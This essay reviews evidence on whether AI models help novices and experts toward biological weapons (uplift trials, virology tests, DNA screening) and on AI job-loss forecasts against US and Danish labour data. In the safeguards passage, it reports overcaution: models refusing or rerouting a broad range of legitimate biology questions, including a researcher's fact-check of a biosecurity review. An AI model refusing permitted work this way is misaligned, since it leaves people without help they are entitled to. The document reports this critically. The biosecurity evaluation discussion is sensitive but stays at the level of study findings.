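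GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though part of that may be because chatbots tend to write long answers. It did not save time. OpenAI called the gains "at most a mild uplift", and none of them was statistically significant.

Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for safety reviews of AI the year before, disputed that last point. Researchers who run many tests will find some apparent effects by luck, so OpenAI had used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold falls to 0.005. Marcus argued that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and so needed no correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant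 if it had tested only total accuracy.

Marcus was right that the correction is a poor fit for a safety test, because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made the same point about its own statistics. But the correction is meant to stop people from picking out the most striking measure after seeing the results. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to tossing five tails in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results were not independent, since the same people did every task and a few able participants could have raised their group's scores on all of them. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five successes had been split at random between the groups, the GPT-4 group would have had at least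 four of them about 17% of the time. Marcus was right to propose a larger trial of experts, with a single test chosen in advance.

Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. Semafor quoted a suggestion by the technology site Gizmodo that OpenAI wanted to ease policymakers' concerns about its product, which is the opposite of the motive alleged in the charge of regulatory capture. However, OpenAI had itself published the figures that Marcus used against it.

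Like RAND, OpenAI tested access to information, not the ability to make anything. Participants had one session of at most five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web. Walsh pointed out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so the scoring may also have understated what some participants knew.

### The argument from rarity

OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. If a lack of information were the main obstacle to biological attacks, one would expect more of them than there have been. The Global Terrorism Database, which Mouton and colleagues consulted, records 209,706 attacks over about 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. That is about 0.017% (RAND's report misprints the share as 0.0001%). Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or nine in total.

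The Bulletin essay attributes this record to the difficulty of the work. Living organisms change and respond unpredictably to handling. People learn to work with them through long trial and error, so a lack of tacit knowledge is a greater barrier than a lack of materials. On this view, a chatbot that explains the existing literature does not remove a real obstacle, because a lack of such explanations never stopped anyone.

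The record is good evidence against a wave of attacks by novices using the internet. It is weaker evidence against a single catastrophic attack, because 50 years without one is compatible with an annual chance as high as 6%. (At that rate, the chance of 50 years without such an attack is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%.) Whether attacks will stay rare also depends on why they have been rare. Better AI may change little if the reason is that few people want to commit them. But if the reason is that laboratory skill is scarce, as the essay argues, an AI system able to teach that skill would remove the main barrier. None of the trials of 2023 and 2024 tested whether an AI system could teach it.

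### Opinion at the end of 2024

By December 2024 most of the published evidence favoured the critics. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. They cited a US biotechnology commission's finding that language models did not significantly increase the danger because they added nothing to what was already on the internet. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but had not given the number of participants or said whether the result was statistically significant.

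Peppin and colleagues also considered specialised biological tools, which are AI systems trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. In principle, these could help someone design a new pathogen, whereas a chatbot mostly explains known ones. Because the tools still made basic errors and needed expert users, the researchers judged that the risk came largely from states and highly skilled groups. They recommended studying every step from intention to release, since nobody had yet measured how better information affects the later steps.

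Several of the reviewers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, which sells language models, and the others included Kapoor and Bommasani. The review could still be right, but it was not an independent confirmation of the marginal-risk argument. The reviewers also overstated their evidence in the summary, where they wrote that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. RAND had recorded a slight decrease, and the reviewers themselves listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They were more careful about the future, and wrote that it "would be irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of AI adding to biological risk.

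OpenAI had already reported that its new reasoning model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though it judged that the model could not replace the hands-on skills a novice would lack. The critics had a strong case against the 2023 headlines claiming that chatbots had already put such weapons within easy reach, but they had no comparable evidence against Amodei's forecast, which still had at least six months to run. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected some of its next models to reach its high-risk category for biology (Fortune, 2025). The same year, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's (2025) *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title contradicts RAND's 2024 finding.

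## Biology trials and the bioweapons warning, 2025 to 2026

The warning about biological weapons gained new support in early 2025, when AI models began to outscore specialists on questions about practical laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve problems in difficult virology experiments. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, each answering questions in their own specialties. The experts averaged 22.1%. The 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to its system card, Anthropic's description of the model and its safety tests.

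The experts could use the internet while they worked, so these scores count against the view, common among critics in 2024, that chatbots add nothing to what a search engine finds. The scores are weaker evidence about laboratory work, because a test question describes the failed experiment, while a beginner at the bench may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. Additional software checked users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. Its policy required them unless the company could show that the model was well short of a dangerous level of ability.

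Anthropic based the decision partly on a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift. Other companies had published even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

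The policy is a mild version of the precautionary principle that Thierer criticised. It requires the developer to show that the model is safe, but the safeguards were voluntary, covered one subject and could be removed later. A company that adds safeguards because it is unsure has not shown that its model is dangerous, so citing the safeguards as proof of the danger is circular.

### The Active Site trial

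*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large test of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. The researchers, most of whom work at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the test in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

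The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no technical instruction. The five tasks used low-risk materials and simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

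Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
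| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance (*P* = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. So AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, but not to have helped more of them finish.

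Based on records of what participants typed, this may be because the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, although they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. People with AI ordered their materials sooner than those without it but were about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

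AI companies had an interest in the trial's outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind judging made the result hard to influence.

### What the pooled estimate allows

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. At the low completion rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

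After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). For example, if 10 in 100 novices could complete a new task using only the internet, the best guess is that about 14 in 100 could do so with AI, with a range from about 7 to about 26.

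A multiplier of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. The interval includes 1, so AI may have been useless or even a slight hindrance. But most of the interval is above 1, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped. A critic who says the trial proved that AI gives novices no help is mistaken, because the results don't rule out a benefit.

The interval doesn't support a claim of dangerous help either. Even a multiplier of 2.62 would apply only to individual tasks, some of them simpler than the real work. The trial left out setting up a laboratory, buying supplies and joining the stages together. A multiplier can't measure danger by itself, because the danger also depends on how many people would try and how many of them would fail at the stages the trial left out.

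The trial does count against a very large effect on beginners, such as the jump to 40% that the researchers had planned for. This supports the critics, although it applies to the models of mid-2025. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, so that companies would have something better than written tests to rely on between trials.

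A smaller laboratory trial points the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the ChatGPT group would still have at least three of those four successes about 26% of the time by chance. The paper reports that after a second attempt the totals were four of five with ChatGPT and three of five without it, but its description of the second attempts implies two of five for the group without it. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. In early trial runs, another version of ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't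 have.

### Why the desk study found so much more

Zhang and colleagues published results in the same month as the Active Site trial that look very different from it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked only on paper or on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience, did longer computing tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

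The two multipliers measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, and Hong and colleagues counted living cells and working DNA. On a written test, a novice who copies a correct answer from a model gets full credit. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so some novices must have ignored or spoiled good answers. In the laboratory, novices would also have to notice when the model was wrong and carry out its advice by hand.

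Participants in the desk study knew which group they were in, a few found test questions online, and ten people is a small sample for the written part. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain an effect of this size. The study's most worrying finding is that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards in place in mid-2025. That figure reflects only participants' own impressions, and the companies have since tightened their safeguards.

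The two studies support a narrower version of each side's claims. AI can give a beginner expert-level answers, which critics doubted in 2024. But few beginners became competent laboratory workers within eight weeks using those answers, although the warning's supporters had feared that many would.

### Trained biologists and the models of 2026

Anthropic has run trials with 2026 models, but on paper and mostly with trained scientists. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

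The 12 people who used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. Their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical errors, missing Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, which was an average below 1.8. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical errors, so it would have failed.

Results can vary widely between groups this small. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for people using Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. The newer model was probably not worse, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the Opus 4.6 group had three. But if an extra day or a few weaker participants can outweigh the gains from a newer model, the improvement with Mythos Preview could also be partly luck.

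In mid-2026 Anthropic tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Every plan had critical gaps. The model tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway.

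An exercise in crop defence gave Anthropic more reason to worry. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If AI can stand in for a rare specialist in defending crops, it may also do so in designing weapons. However, every team used AI, and nobody tested whether the strategies would work.

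Anthropic concluded that the model could probably help a well-funded team of experts develop a new biological weapon faster and with a better chance of success. It rated the catastrophic risk as "low, but higher than for any previous model". The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. It criticises the company for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts and for not asking outsiders to check the result. This should concern critics of the warnings as much as supporters, because both have to rely on the company's own account.

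These trials can also be used to judge a forecast Amodei made in July 2023. He saw a substantial risk that by July 2026, without safeguards, AI would fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack. When Anthropic tested its models with the safeguards removed, critical pieces were still missing. But he had forecast a risk, not a certainty, and the models moved a long way in the direction he expected. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and treats the model as if it could.

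The resulting safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Claude Fable 5 sent users to a weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, had the same problem with other models. He recalls in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that nearly every model he tried refused to help fact-check his review of biosecurity research. Anthropic gives vetted researchers fuller access, which reduces the problem for them.

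### What the forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most respondents overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
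|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the institute's 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and specialists underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests, but here they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Together, these mistakes suggest that people who raise their forecasts of physical danger after every new test score will tend to overestimate it. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to be sure.

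The institute also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own figures, only 26 of the 65 who answered again did so, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

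Expected deaths, the *p* × *D* of the earlier inequality, are the probability multiplied by the number of deaths. The survey set only a minimum outbreak size, so the table uses that minimum and a much larger outbreak as illustrations. The last column is based on another survey question, in which forecasters imagined a repeat trial where 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points.

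| Deaths if the outbreak happens | Expected deaths at 0.3% | Expected deaths at 0.2% | Added by a fivefold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| 10 million | 30,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

A critic can point out that 0.2% means a 99.8% chance of no such outbreak in 2028, that the figure includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, and that it fell when evidence became available. Someone worried about AI can reply that 20,000 expected deaths in one year would justify a lot of precaution. If the chance stayed at 0.2% every year, the chance of at least one such outbreak in 25 years would be about 5%. Both use the number correctly, but they disagree about how large the outbreak would be and how much of the risk comes from AI, and the survey's median is not enough to answer either question.

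The median also does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

Most forecasters still expect AI's help to grow, but slowly. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A repeat with current models would be the most direct test of the warning, since the published trials of 2026 models cover only written plans.

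### How hard is laboratory skill to learn?

Many critics attribute the Active Site result to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues, in an essay republished by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), that AI helps people acquire knowledge faster but that the physical work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently advanced model could become a source of tacit knowledge by answering questions as problems come up.

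Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, replied to the critics in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or in weeks alone. Learning to follow a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which American universities teach on a large scale. Those universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

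The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet grew human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. That supports SecureBio. But only 12% of the same group produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA, even with eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Part of the difficulty with the DNA was choosing the right materials, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle.

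SecureBio's argument also helps the critics. If people can easily learn basic skills without AI, then AI adds little risk at that stage, even though the existing risk is larger than people thought. AI would matter most for judgement, which is scarce and takes years to acquire. Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5 weakest at judgement, although the crop-disease exercise suggests that it can already replace some specialists.

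Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. OpenAI has reported that, in work with a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient over several rounds of experiments. This shows that a model can improve real laboratory work when capable people carry out its suggestions, but it doesn't measure how much better they did than they would have without AI.

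Other critics think the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, grants that an AI model without safeguards could help someone handle, grow and store a dangerous organism. But he thinks obtaining the right strain and spreading it effectively would remain hard, and that writers who warn of AI-assisted attacks usually leave these problems out. He also questions who would want such a weapon, since a violent loner can buy a gun and a state can use agents it already knows.

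His question about motive now has a partial answer. Jetelina describes five cases published by Anthropic in which people used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons, one of them possibly tied to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. The cases show that some people are interested, but not that any were close to having a weapon. Mauroni's point about obtaining the organism is stronger, because somebody could stop an attacker at that step regardless of what AI can teach.

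### Checking DNA orders

The signatories of a June 2026 letter asked for DNA orders to be screened, which is a check on materials rather than on AI models. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and find out who the customer is. The check works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or years of training.

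A person can therefore support screening while believing that AI warnings are inflated. Screening guards one of the steps that Mauroni considers hardest, and it would be useful against an attacker who never used an AI model. It also gives a government much less power than requiring a licence to develop AI would, which keeps *C* small.

Screening can't stop someone who steals an organism, collects one from nature or buys from a company that doesn't check. AI may also weaken screening, and developers test for this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could not reliably design DNA that would both function and pass screening. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did so for two of ten target organisms on at least one screening method, but the company was not confident that the result would carry over to a real attempt.

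New organisms are even harder to detect with a check that relies on resemblance to known ones. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites recent work in which scientists used AI to help create viruses that had not existed before. Guerra proposes building layered defences before AI's abilities in this area are beyond doubt.

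## The job-loss forecast and the labour data, 2025 to 2026

Forecasts of job loss are easier to check than warnings about biological weapons, because governments count workers every month. The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reported his view that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. He thought it very possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no job.

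### What the forecast implies

In November 2026, 170.5 million Americans were working or looking for work, and 6.9 million of them (4.0%) were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In a labour force of that size, the forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment would mean 17.1 million to 34.1 million people out of work, which is 10.2 million to 27.2 million more than in November.

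Amodei's forecast covers the period from the end of May 2026 to the end of May 2030. If unemployment has not reached 10% by then, the scenario he described will not have happened. To reach 10%, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month for the next 42 months, whereas over the past year it fell by about 76,000 a month.

Amodei said "could", so even a stable labour market in 2030 would not prove that he had misjudged the risk. The part of his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check than the rest, because there is no official count of those jobs.

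### Why critics expected less

People have feared automation for two centuries, and critics say those fears have always been wrong. James Lewis's essay for the think tank CSIS, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, traces the fear back to the Luddites and argues that automation creates more jobs than it destroys. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, notes that US civilian employment has grown by 145% since 1962. Forecasters also have a poor record. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy growth.

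This history covers the long run, whereas Amodei predicted a spike in unemployment within five years. Employment can more than double over six decades and still fall sharply for a few of those years.

Critics also argue that AI replaces tasks, not jobs. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the US government's job database in which Claude handles every task. Whether the leftover tasks save the job depends on demand. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work, and customers buy *g* times as much of the product, the number of workers is multiplied by

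*g* × (1 − *a*)

When AI does 90% of the work, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, half the jobs disappear. Optimists expect lower prices to create the extra demand. They call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that people burned more coal once steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo notes that the numbers of radiologists and call-centre workers have held steady or grown.

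Some people also suspect that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice called "AI washing". Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted 17,375 job cuts explicitly linked to AI in the first nine months of 2025, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). That is about one for every 10,000 people in the labour force, and the true number would be smaller if some of those cuts were AI washing. But layoff counts leave out jobs that employers never advertise, and most of the evidence of harm concerns hiring.

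### Sacks and the reported retreat

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, drew on some of these objections in August 2025 when he wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. He argued that models need context and heavy prompting, and that somebody has to verify their output. He also endorsed the saying that you won't lose your job to AI but to someone who uses AI better than you.

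His premise has weakened because AI agents now work through far longer tasks, but his conclusion has held up better, at least for total employment. The saying offers little comfort to beginners. If one experienced employee with AI can do the work of a small team, the employer may not hire them at all, however well they use AI.

In June 2026 Sacks, by then the former AI czar, wrote that "Dario and Sam have begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss". He was arguing against a bill for public ownership of AI firms (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Ten days earlier, Rogelberg had written that both men were "admitting they were wrong" (Rogelberg 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*).

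In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI chief Sam Altman expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years. On 26 May he said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected it to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by now. He added that the risk was real and that "it still may" come about.

In the remarks Rogelberg quotes, Amodei did not admit an error. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which then expands to fill their time. By the formula above, every job survives only if demand rises tenfold. Rogelberg also describes Amodei's original forecast as the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level", which makes the retreat look bigger than it was.

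Amodei's other statements that year were at least as strong as his forecast. In January he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In June he said that significant, enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Sacks was therefore partly right about Altman, but his claim about Amodei was true for a month at most.

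Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rogelberg's headline suggests a connection. If the executives softened their message to please investors, that is a problem for critics who had called the original alarm a sales technique.

Anthropic has no single position on job losses. In July McCrory wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and that he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His prediction can be checked in July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's.

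### Denmark: wide adoption, small effects

The most reassuring study is Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and again in 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces, and the economists linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among people who adopted chatbots with the change among those who did not.

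They found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and their confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1%. The March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, uses later data to rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The result holds for early-career jobs, intensive users and workplaces that invested heavily in AI.

The study is evidence against slow adoption as the explanation for the lack of job losses, because most Danish employers in these occupations had already introduced chatbots. But the chatbots saved users only about 3% of their time, so demand would have to grow by only about 3% to keep everyone employed. Employers mostly responded by rearranging tasks and adding new ones, such as checking AI output.

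The surveys date from before companies could give AI agents hours of work at a time. The effects of a tool that saves 3% of a worker's time are a poor guide to the effects of one that saves half of it, so the Danish result is much stronger evidence against claims that AI had already disrupted work by 2024 than against a forecast for 2030.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

American payroll records are less reassuring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then tracked each age group separately.

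Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would stand at 110% of the old level and not 89%. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers are hiring fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs are no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before. The declines are largest where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has barely changed.

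The published estimates rose from 13% in August 2025 to 16% that November and 19% in August 2026, but they are not comparable because the first two adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the third is the simple comparison above. By the simple measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive after they improved their data processing.

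ADP's clients are not typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the payroll data but only about 2% in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The economists describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

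### How total employment stays calm

An 11% fall for one group of workers can disappear in a national total. In the ADP data, the arithmetic for workers aged 22 to 25 is:

| Occupations | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% | −6.3 points |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% | +4.3 points |
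| All | 100% | | −2.0 points |

This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the lost jobs in exposed occupations took less than 0.7 points off total employment. Over the same period total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Another reason the unemployment rate is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs is that it counts only people who have no job and have looked for one in the past month. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but serves coffee counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed.

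The same problem affects a series of reports from Yale University's Budget Lab that critics of the forecast often cite. The first, in October 2025, measured how far the mix of occupations had shifted in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The usual measure is a dissimilarity index, which adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of workers and halves the sum. If 3% of workers moved from office jobs to nursing, the index would be 3%. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, and the shift had begun before AI came into wide use. Later data led to the same conclusion, and EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment.

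An index of this kind would detect mass replacement of white-collar workers but not a law firm that, over the years, hires one experienced lawyer in place of two beginners, because that would hardly change the mix of occupations. The Yale and Stanford results are therefore compatible.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

Even if the gap for young workers is real, AI may not have caused it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made beginners harder to train, and school closures may have left some graduates less prepared.

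Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with and without statistical controls. The table gives the difference for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Control | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
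| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Over-hiring explains part of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. But they had lost the pandemic gain by November 2022 and kept falling behind for more than three years afterwards. Leaving out technology firms hardly changes the result.

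Education is the hardest of these to rule out. Controlling for education halves the estimate, which may mean that something other than AI has hurt the market for graduates. But AI may also be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and in earlier decades. They compared young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with the rest. On this combined measure, young workers' relative employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI existed.

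Young office workers evidently suffer in downturns whatever the technology, so the pattern alone cannot show that AI is the cause. But the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out, and the recent fall is larger than Meng and Chen normally find outside downturns. In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries also shrank for older workers, but this has not clearly happened this time. A second public source shows a fall of about 12% calculated one way and an insignificant 2% calculated another.

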